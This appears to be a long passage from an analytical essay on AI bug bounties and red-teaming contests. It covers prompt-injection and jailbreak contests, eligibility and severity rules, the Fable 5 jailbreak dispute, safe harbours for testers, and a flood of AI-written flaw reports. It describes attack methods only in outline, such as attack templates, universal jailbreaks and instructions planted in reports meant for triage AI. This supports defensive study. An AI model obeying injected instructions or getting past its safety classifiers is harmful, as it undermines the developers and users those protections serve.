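Gray Swan and the UK institute selected 4,700 attacks from the contest as a benchmark, a standard test for later models. They kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which allows at most 4,840, so the benchmark's size mostly reflects this limit rather than the number of flaws.

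Before counting successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies used against the same model in the same scenario, so a copy with one word changed counted as a new success. When they looked for near-copies, they found that one participant had written 63 successful attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They also sorted all attempts into 27 broad strategies, several of which were well known before the contest.

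The contest therefore found 8,648 flaws if each success counts as one, 27 if each strategy does, and fewer if strategies the developer already knew are excluded. Each success cost less than $5 in prize money, and each strategy about $1,500. The lower figure is reasonable for a developer collecting examples to train a classifier, since variations on a strategy help the classifier learn to recognise it. A developer who wants to know how many separate weaknesses remain should use a figure closer to the higher one and exclude the strategies it already knew.

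Some attacks also succeeded partly by luck. Each needed to work only once to count, and many failed when Dziemian and colleagues ran them again on the same model. Some would not qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, which requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time.

Successes rose almost in proportion to attempts throughout the two main weeks of the contest. Maillart and colleagues found that discovery in software bounties, by contrast, slows sharply within weeks. The difference could mean that AI models have so many flaws that two weeks of searching hardly depletes them. It could equally mean that participants found a few good templates early and kept applying them to new scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues did see success rates jump for some models when participants discovered a template that worked widely.

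Successful attacks also differ greatly in value. The researchers kept 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks they kept for Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A sponsor would learn more from a few attacks on the strongest model than from hundreds on the weakest, so it makes little sense to pay the same for each.

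Some organisers try to reward rare solutions. Microsoft gave bonus points for solving a challenge early or for solving one that few others had, and IMDA (2026), the Singapore agency that ran the government contest, adjusted points according to how many people solved each challenge. Other rules can have the opposite effect. *The Attacker Moves Second (2025)* describes a contest that gave $200 to whoever had the shortest working prompt for a challenge, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This encourages participants to refine an attack that is already known, although a shorter version may show more clearly which part makes the attack succeed.

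### What the money bought

| Test | Participants | Money | Per participant | Per hour | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty | 183 | $95,000 | $519 | $20 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 339 | $55,000 | $162 | $15 | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
| Gray Swan and UK institute, agents | About 2,000 | $171,800 | $86 | Unknown | 62,000 successes |
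| Gray Swan, prompt injection | 464 | $40,000 | $86 | Unknown | 8,648 successes |
| Microsoft, LLMail-Inject | 621 | $10,000 | $16 | Unknown | 370,724 submissions |

The private bounty's hourly figure could be anywhere from $13 to $29 because the hours are uncertain. The $95,000 includes almost $3,000 that Anthropic paid participants for answering surveys. None of the figures includes staff time, computing or platform fees.

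By these figures, Anthropic paid little for the search. Finifter and colleagues' comparison used $500 a day for a browser developer, which is about $60 an hour, and that was in 2013. Anthropic paid a third of that or less per hour, because most participants earned nothing. In the demonstration, 335 of the 339 participants went unpaid. They may have enjoyed it or learned something, but a company can't count on thousands of unpaid hours every time it has a new classifier to test.

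Serious findings were expensive. The demonstration cost $55,000 for one universal jailbreak, or $27,500 each if the borderline one counts. The private bounty paid $95,000, which works out at about $10,600 for each of its nine best reports, but it produced no universal jailbreak. In the 2025 agent contest, each success cost $2.77. Most of that difference comes from the task, because participants in the agent contest had to make an agent misbehave once, while Anthropic's participants had to get past purpose-built classifiers on every question with a single method.

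### What each way of buying is good for

Contests are a cheap source of example attacks. The attacks from the agent contest became a benchmark, and most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Gray Swan gave each participating company the prompt injections that had worked on its own models, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the US. Contests also let researchers compare many models under the same conditions. Gray Swan hid the models' names in its prompt injection contest so that participants couldn't target the model reputed to be weakest.

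Invite-only bounties get more sustained effort from participants. Those in Anthropic's private bounty spent more than twice as long on average as those in the public demonstration, and later participants had to document how they developed their attacks. Anthropic can also tell invited participants about defences it might not want to describe in public. But some people appear to have used their free model access for other things, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time. Anthropic also replaced its general credits with access to a single test model.

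The evidence on contracts is thinner, because companies rarely publish what contracted testers found or what they cost. Experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage system when bounty participants couldn't, which suggests that a few specialists with good tools can find what a larger group misses. Cunningham and colleagues don't say who those experts were or whether anyone paid them, but they thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for testing versions of the system. A contract lets a company choose what testers examine, including dull or difficult parts of a system that contestants seeking prizes would avoid.

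Contests can help a company find people to hire for other kinds of paid testing. Gray Swan invites its best contestants to work on paid tests, and it runs private contests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best attacker in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, so Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to maintain the supply of skilled attackers.

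## How eligibility rules decide which flaws are reported

A flaw that a programme's rules exclude earns its finder nothing, however serious it is. The rules therefore act as a second price alongside the published reward. A researcher thinking of spending a week on a model can estimate

expected pay = chance of finding a flaw × chance that the rules accept it × chance of reporting it first × reward

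Suppose the reward is $5,000 and she puts the three chances at 20%, 50% and 60%. Her expected earnings for the week are $300. Doubling the reward would double that, and so would rules that made acceptance certain. If the company excludes the kind of flaw she is good at finding, a larger reward won't interest her.

### Scope

Scope, the list of flaws a company will pay for, tends to depend on who would suffer the loss. Google's AI bounty pays for attacks that use a planted calendar invitation to manipulate another user's assistant, or that extract a model's confidential parameters, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first kind of attack harms a customer and the second harms Google. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, partly because it considers them to affect only the user's own session. This reasoning doesn't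 account for other people whom the user harms with the model's help.

Other companies draw similar lines. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for flaw-reporting rules at 264 AI vendors drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them, not even an email address. Of the other 168, only 48 mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often vendors put some of these flaws in or out of scope.

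| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept flaws that break an ordinary security rule and often reject those that consist only of bad output. Eight vendors excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and two because they said they couldn't fix the problem. These counts are small and stop in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty.

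These rules favour security researchers over people who study what models say. They also reward finders for showing that a flaw can do more harm. A jailbreak that only produces a rude answer earns nothing, but the same technique may qualify if the finder can use it to change someone else's account. This gives the company better evidence of harm but takes more of the finder's time.

Some vendors have a separate channel for problems they won't pay for. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. This attracts people who would report for free, but gives professionals no reason to start looking. A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws is harder to interpret. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no rule on AI flaws but still patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

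Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public reports of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's offensive answer than a data leak that was quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors should at least track these problems, without concluding that vendors should pay for reports of them.

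### Attacks that work only some of the time

OpenAI requires a prompt injection to succeed in at least 50% of tries, so one that succeeds in 5% does not qualify. But if the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per try | Meets the 50% threshold? | Attacker's chance in 50 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
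|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | No | 92% | 59 |
| 20% | No | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 50% | Yes | Almost 100% | 5 |

The last column shows why a company might want a threshold anyway. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack work, a triager needs five tries if it succeeds 50% of the time, but 59 if it succeeds 5% of the time. Software can repeat short tests quickly, so this reason for a threshold is strongest for attacks on agents that take a long time to finish each task. Without any minimum, people could also send in every strange answer they had seen once.

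The attacker's 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries assumes that each try is independent. Suppose instead that an attack always works on one in twenty users' assistants, because of how those users have set them up, and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but trying it 50 times on the same user gives the attacker only a 5% chance, so he would have to try it on many users. A company should therefore ask whether an attack fails at random or fails only on certain systems.

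A threshold also makes borderline cases a matter of luck. If a triager runs each attack ten times and accepts it after at least five successes, she will reject an attack with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time and accept one with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time.

The 50% rule favours finders who patiently refine an attack until it works reliably, and discourages those who find rare but very damaging failures. A company could instead pay a smaller reward for a less reliable attack, taking into account how many times an attacker could try and how much damage one success would do. OpenAI's detailed rules, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, allow some flexibility by accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

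### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety bounty

By June 2026, OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six flaws, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, which was also the minimum, so every reward in that period must have been $250. The first two rewards, paid within days of the launch, averaged $500. If the other four were $250 each, OpenAI had paid $2,000 in total.

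The post describes the six rewards as the result of a programme that began in July 2025, but OpenAI opened it to the public only on March 25, 2026. Six rewards in the roughly three months since then is about two a month. Quinn reported that OpenAI's security bounty had paid for 417 flaws by spring 2026, which is about twelve a month since 2023. The safety bounty paid rewards more slowly, but the two programmes differ less in their monthly rates than in their totals.

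The post offers three explanations. The most likely, according to the post, is that OpenAI's products are already robust. The other two are that too few people know about the bounty and that OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Saving money on rewards seems a weak motive, since a few more payments of $250 would hardly matter to a company that offers $100,000 for a software flaw. Saving staff time would be a stronger motive for rejecting reports.

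The rules may also explain much of the shortage. Many successful attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection contest failed when repeated. If attacks on OpenAI's agents are as unreliable, the agents could have many flaws even if few reports meet a 50% threshold. According to Kovacs, the highest reward also requires that the problem be severe and consistently reproducible, and that the report include steps to mitigate it. An outsider who can't see how OpenAI trained or connected its systems may struggle to suggest a good fix.

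OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the number of reports it received and its reasons for rejecting them. Few reports would suggest that the bounty was little known or paid too little. If many reports described real attacks that fell short of the threshold, the rules would be the likely cause. Many hours of skilled testing that found few flaws would be evidence that the products were robust. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, which would also help researchers avoid spending time on flaws that won't qualify.

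### Severity levels

Once a company accepts a flaw, its severity usually determines the reward. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, gives examples. If an attacker can use an assistant to change another user's password, the flaw is critical and might earn $7,000. If the assistant reveals harmless internal instructions, the flaw is minor and might earn $500.

Severity ratings favour researchers who can demonstrate the full damage a flaw could cause, which can conflict with rules meant to limit damage during testing. Anthropic requires a working demonstration but forbids researchers to exploit a flaw beyond what is needed to prove it exists. A researcher who stops there may get a lower severity rating than the flaw deserves, but one who goes further may lose her legal protection.

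Companies also use severity ratings to direct researchers towards particular products. Anthropic treats flaws in preview and beta features as less severe for the first month after release. It therefore pays less for obvious mistakes in unfinished software, but researchers have less reason to look just as people start using a feature. OpenAI's short campaigns for new features give researchers more reason to look during that period.

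Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each intended to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity score for software flaws. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop Anthropic's scale, according to Quartz (2026).

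A reviewer scores a jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker, how broadly it works, how easily the attacker can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it, then adds up the scores. Anthropic lowers the first score if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The breadth score is zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. The last score, which Anthropic calls discoverability, is the maximum for a public jailbreak and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

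The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known ones.

Anthropic doesn't propose using the scale to set rewards, and a company that did so should leave out discoverability. A jailbreak that everyone can find on social media calls for a more urgent response, but a company that paid according to the total score would favor easy discoveries over those that took months of expert work. A finder could even raise the score by publishing the jailbreak before reporting it.

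### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

A company can also reject a report by deciding that it doesn't describe a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it using several AI agents. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

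Anthropic replied that this wasn't a true jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into answering requests it would normally refuse, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers. In its view, a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core protections and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

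Anthropic said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. One possible explanation is that Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers could therefore think they had broken Fable 5 when they were reading an answer from Opus.

The two sides were partly arguing about a definition. If a jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, then getting past a Fable 5 refusal counts, even if the answer is useless to an attacker. Anthropic was instead asking whether the method created a serious danger. Its argument is stronger on that question, provided Fable 5's own answers contained only public information, as it claimed. But Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, and outsiders couldn't tell from the screenshots alone which model had written each answer.

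Anthropic's draft severity scale, published a few weeks later, handles such cases better. A cybersecurity jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new still counts as a jailbreak, but at level CJS-0. The finder and the company can then agree that a method works while disagreeing about how much it matters. Getting Claude to reveal its internal instructions doesn't count as a cybersecurity risk under the scale, and Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

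### First finders and duplicates

Paying only the first person to report a flaw stops friends from sharing one discovery and collecting several rewards. It also favours people who search quickly, report early and look in places that others ignore. A researcher who spends two extra weeks working out how a flaw arises may lose the whole reward to someone who submits a shorter report first.

Duplicate reports help a company judge how easily others could find a flaw. If ten people independently report the same jailbreak within a week, attackers can probably find it too, whereas a single report leaves more reason to hope that it is obscure. If only the first person is paid, the other nine learn not to bother next time, and some may publish or sell what they have. A small payment for each independent duplicate would reduce this risk, but the company would need to distinguish independent finders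 from friends sharing one discovery.

From April to June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions. Once someone had won, other participants could hope only for a smaller, discretionary award and had little reason to continue. This would have made it harder for OpenAI to learn how many universal jailbreaks the model had.

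Deciding when two jailbreaks are the same is also difficult. Anthropic pays one bounty per underlying cause. Applied strictly to models, that rule could make almost every jailbreak a duplicate, since all of them exploit what a model learned in training. Treating every change of wording as a new jailbreak would be just as unreasonable. HackerOne recommends a fixed payment for each kind of forbidden result, such as $250 for getting a model to produce an image with blood in it, because many methods may lead to the same result. This is simple to administer, but a finder earns nothing extra for a method that also works on other requests.

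### Vetted entry and secrecy

OpenAI vets applicants to its biology bounty for experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity. Vetting reduces the number of poor reports and the risk of helping a would-be attacker practise. But it also favours people with a relevant job or a public record of similar work, and talented amateurs may have neither. For example, the lawyer from Melbourne who did best in Gray Swan's early contests might have had trouble being accepted.

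*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests letting newcomers qualify by attacking a test system that contains nothing sensitive. To save staff time, an AI model could grade their attempts. This would let a company select people for skill rather than for their previous employers, though the company still wouldn't know how they intended to use that skill.

OpenAI's secrecy agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The case for secrecy is strong in biology because publishing a working method would help attackers immediately, while the developer might need weeks to train a better classifier. The method might also work on open-weight models, which nobody can update.

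But developers can keep a flaw secret from the public and still share it with each other. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and there is a 30% chance that attackers will discover it before the fourth company does. Telling the other three companies lets them start on a fix. If each of the four has a 2% chance of leaking it, the total risk of a leak is about 8%, so sharing is probably worthwhile if they can act quickly. With fifty recipients, the risk would be 64%, and sharing would be a worse idea.

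Secrecy agreements can also prevent people from warning others who use the same software. In 2026 Anthropic changed its agreements so that partners using its Mythos model could tell others about the software flaws they found. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase could then formally share such findings with smaller banks for the first time.

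The rules of Anthropic's ordinary bounty are less restrictive than OpenAI's biology agreement. Researchers need Anthropic's written permission before telling anyone else about a flaw, but they may report similar flaws to other companies. They also may not demand payment before handing over the details. That rules out extortion, but researchers who distrust Anthropic must still reveal the flaw before they know what they will earn.

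Companies can also limit how long flaws stay secret. In November 2026, in response to the growing use of AI to find software flaws, Anthropic shortened its window for disclosing them from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A long delay protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, so it protects them less when attackers can find it sooner.

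### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model's protections often requires breaking its terms of service. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, leading AI companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked a ban or even a lawsuit. This risk deters independent academics more than anonymous attackers, who can open new accounts and don't intend to publish under their own names.

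*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes a legal safe harbour for good-faith researchers and a technical one that would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if an automatic system bans them. It also argues that companies' own access programmes are no substitute, because they are underfunded, represent too few people and leave researchers dependent on the company. An open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour attracted more than 350 signatures.

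In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under the main federal hacking law against good-faith security researchers. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, warned in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination may not be looking for a security flaw.

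HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party takes legal action over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone testing one jailbreak on four companies' models would need protection from all four.

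Anthropic's bounty policy lets Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against this and says the two sides should try to agree or, failing that, look to common standards. It also says that adopting a safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company can therefore protect a researcher who tests for jailbreaks without paying her.

Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. Vendors with detailed policies were more likely to include both, so the difference doesn't show that mentioning AI flaws led companies to offer safe harbour.

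No company can promise people who report flaws immunity from criminal law. If an image model produces sexual images of children, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one had guidance on such material. Someone who finds this kind of flaw might reasonably decide that it is safer not to report it.

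### Sharing reports between companies

Even a finder who wants to warn everyone may not know how. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often had to enter much the same information in several forms, which ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, so fear of legal trouble may deter some people from reporting. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

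One solution is a single form that sends a report to every developer and public body the finder selects. It has six required questions and asks for more detail only when relevant. The form accepts any kind of flaw, but directs reports of child abuse material to the proper authorities instead. It builds on its designers' 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. HackerOne says its AI safe harbour follows recommendations from this paper and others.

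Shared reporting should help most with flaws that affect several models. It would also help people who find a flaw by accident and won't spend long filling in forms. Where only the first person to report a flaw is paid, it could let a finder establish her claim at several companies at once. But a bounty that requires secrecy may prevent her from using the shared form, and this could make the most dangerous jailbreaks the hardest to share.

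Longpre and colleagues accept that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their system doesn't store reports, which reduces the danger, but each recipient still has to protect its own copy. They consulted 49 experts and had researchers try early versions with real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up fixes. The system also doesn't pay anyone, so a professional would still have reason to report first to the company with the best reward, and to tell the others only if that company's rules allowed it.

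## What changes when AI tools do the searching

An AI tool can now search a program for flaws, write up what it finds and fill in the reporting form. This has made finding and reporting flaws far cheaper. The company's cost of checking a report has fallen much less, so a bounty that made sense at the old costs may not make sense now.

### Cheap reports and expensive checks

A finder who isn't sure that a flaw is real gains by reporting it anyway if

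chance that the company accepts it × reward > cost of writing the report

Suppose the reward is $500 and writing a convincing report takes $100 worth of the finder's time. The finder will write it only if he thinks it has a better than 1 in 5 chance of earning the reward. If an AI tool writes it for $1, any report with a better than 1 in 500 chance is worth sending. The effort of writing used to filter out weak reports before they reached the company.

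A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, in which the search software company describes its own bounty. If a check costs $150,

checking cost per valid flaw = $150 ÷ share of reports that are valid

If each report costs $150 to check, checking costs $1,000 per valid flaw when 15% of reports are valid and $3,000 when 5% are. A $500 reward raises the total in the second case to $3,500, of which the finder gets a seventh. If 1 report in 500 were valid, checking alone would cost $75,000 per flaw.

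Raising the reward makes this worse, because reports with a lower chance of earning it become worth sending. At $1,000, the finder gains on average from sending any report with a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid. The best estimates of how many more flaws people report when rewards rise come from Google's increase in 2024, before AI tools wrote most reports. A company that relies on those estimates may underestimate what an increase would cost today.

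### Invented flaws and real ones

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions, first received reports of invented flaws and then a glut of reports of real ones. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, asked people reporting flaws to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account the next day. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards after what Stenberg called an "explosion in AI slop reports" (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*).

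Reports of invented flaws had largely disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports doubled again. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, and that the share curl confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%. By the autumn, stack.watch's *Curl Haxx Curl* listed 69 curl vulnerabilities published in 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025.

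So curl received reports of nearly eight times as many real flaws in a year when it paid for almost none of them. An elasticity can't predict this change, because it measures how finders respond to a reward while the cost of searching stays the same. Some of the free work came from AI companies, which like to show what their models can find. In his weekly email of June 12, Stenberg (2026) wrote that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The work produced 22 issues, and curl had by then confirmed one as a vulnerability. Other projects can't count on as much attention as curl gets.

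In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

A bounty that paid only for vulnerabilities would have rejected 40 of these 45 reports, even though 41 of the 45 pointed to something that needed fixing. A low share of valid reports therefore doesn't prove that a tool is reporting problems that don't exist. The share also depends on how strictly maintainers define a vulnerability, and curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity one. In September a researcher at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time,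 which in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine.

Google's open-source bounty received a similar mixture of reports. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others described real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

Real flaws have been harder on curl's maintainers than invented ones, because each real one needs a fix and a public notice as well as a check. The maintainers refused all reports in July so they could rest. Since October 26 they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help, although this gives attackers a little more time to exploit them.

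### Closures, caps and restructurings

HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026). The increase affected public programmes more than private ones, and programmes covering open-source code most of all, partly because many people ran similar tools on the same code and reported the same flaws. At Bugcrowd, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and *Computing* reports that most were false or of poor quality.

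On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google pointed finders to its other bounties and to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for fixes.

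The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for flaws in open-source software, paused its payments because projects had more real flaws than they could fix. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Google had nearly the opposite problem, with too few real flaws among its reports. For the open-source projects, paying for fixes, as Google does, makes more sense than paying for more discoveries.

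Smaller companies also withdrew. Splunk mentions Superthread, which closed its bounty, and Winston AI, which temporarily closed its public one.

| Programme | Main change | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Ended rewards in January 2026 | Accepts reports without pay (November) |
| Google, open source | Demanded stronger proof from March, paused product reports in October | Supply-chain reports still open; news due in early 2027 (October) |
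| GitHub | Split its bounty into public and invite-only tiers in July | Open, with limits on unproven reporters (July) |
| Apple | Capped each researcher's open reports in June | Open; researchers can request a higher limit (August) |
| Node.js | Lost its funding from the Internet Bug Bounty | Accepts reports without pay (spring) |

### Side effects of limits, deposits and private tiers

A cap on open reports gives researchers a reason to be selective again, because each report takes a place that a better one could have used. Apple keeps its cap secret, and researchers who reach it reportedly wait 30 days before filing again (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*).

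But a cap also delays people who have found many real flaws. The security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). If the cap were five and Apple took a month to deal with each batch, the last five of 50 bugs would wait nine months. Bynario's findings included a chain of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. 9to5Mac reports that Apple began reviewing the findings after the *Financial Times* wrote about Bynario.

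An opinion piece on 9to5Mac objects that attackers face no such cap. That's true, but if Apple's reviewers are already at full capacity, accepting more reports only lengthens the queue. The cap may even help if researchers send their most serious findings first. It does the most harm to productive researchers whose record gives Apple reason to trust them, though Apple says researchers can easily request a higher limit.

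Deposits deter weak reports more directly, and Oyama and colleagues discuss platforms that require them. Suppose a finder loses a $50 deposit if the company rejects his report. If the report costs $1 to produce and the reward is $500, it is worth sending only if its chance of acceptance is at least about 9%, compared with 0.2% without the deposit. With a $10,000 reward, the same deposit raises the required chance to only about 0.5%. Raising it to 9% would take a deposit of about $1,000, which many honest researchers couldn't afford or wouldn't trust a company to return. A company that kept the deposits would also profit from rejecting real flaws, so a third party should hold the money.

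GitHub uses reputation instead. Someone without a good enough record on HackerOne gets up to four initial submissions, and those who do well can join a private tier with much higher pay. GitHub (2026) sets these rates:

| Severity | Public | Invite-only | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
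| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

A newcomer with a critical flaw therefore gives up at least $20,000 compared with an established researcher. This works like an entry fee for someone who plans to find more flaws. The gap is riskier for GitHub when the newcomer has only one flaw and somebody else will pay $20,000 for it. In Zhou and Hui's terms, the private rate wins over only persuadable attackers who are already members. A few very productive newcomers also supplied much of the benefit of Google's 2024 increase, so a barrier that discouraged such people could do more harm than the spam it stopped.

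HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before they submit to a bounty. This makes a ban much harder to evade than when Stenberg tried banning people, because a banned user can't just open another account. But finders who have something to hide or fear legal trouble may keep the flaw secret or sell it. HackerOne still lets anyone report flaws to its programmes outside the bounties.

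### Using AI to check the reports

Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. It built a system that uses Anthropic's Claude to assess whether a claimed flaw is real and what an attacker would gain from it. A second AI review then challenges the assessment, and if the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine. Processing a typical report costs about $2. Elastic found that the system agreed with its engineers' past decisions in 85% of 764 cases.

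That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if 15% of reports were valid, a program that rejected everything would also agree with the engineers 85% of the time. Elastic's system does better than that, since engineers had accepted 68% of the reports it marked as valid in a sample of 300. But a company also needs to know how many real flaws such a system would reject.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real. Having people check them all costs $150,000, or $3,000 per real flaw. An AI filter that costs $2 a report sends 200 of them on for people to check, including 45 of the real ones. The total falls to $32,000, or about $710 per real flaw found. The company saves $118,000 but misses five flaws, so the filter is worthwhile if a missed flaw costs it less than about $23,600 on average. A company whose worst flaws could cost it millions would want a second look at anything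 potentially severe.

Elastic avoids this choice by having a person make the final decision on every report, which saves less time. HackerOne lets AI agents close clear duplicates, spam and similar reports, and the agents process close to half of all reports. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it. HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simple cases.

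A triage system of this kind is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, because anyone can submit a report that contains instructions to the AI. Elastic therefore doesn't let its system contact researchers or approve anything by itself.

A company can also ask for proof that is cheap to check. Apple has introduced flags that let researchers show objectively that an attack worked. XBOW, an AI tool that topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities, confirms its findings with conventional software. Its leader explains in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that this is because language models are unreliable at judging whether a flaw is real. If proof cuts the cost of checking a report from $150 to $5, the company spends only $100 on checking per real flaw, even when just 5% of reports are valid.

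### Why OpenAI raised its rewards

OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, a month after Google's pause. It also planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

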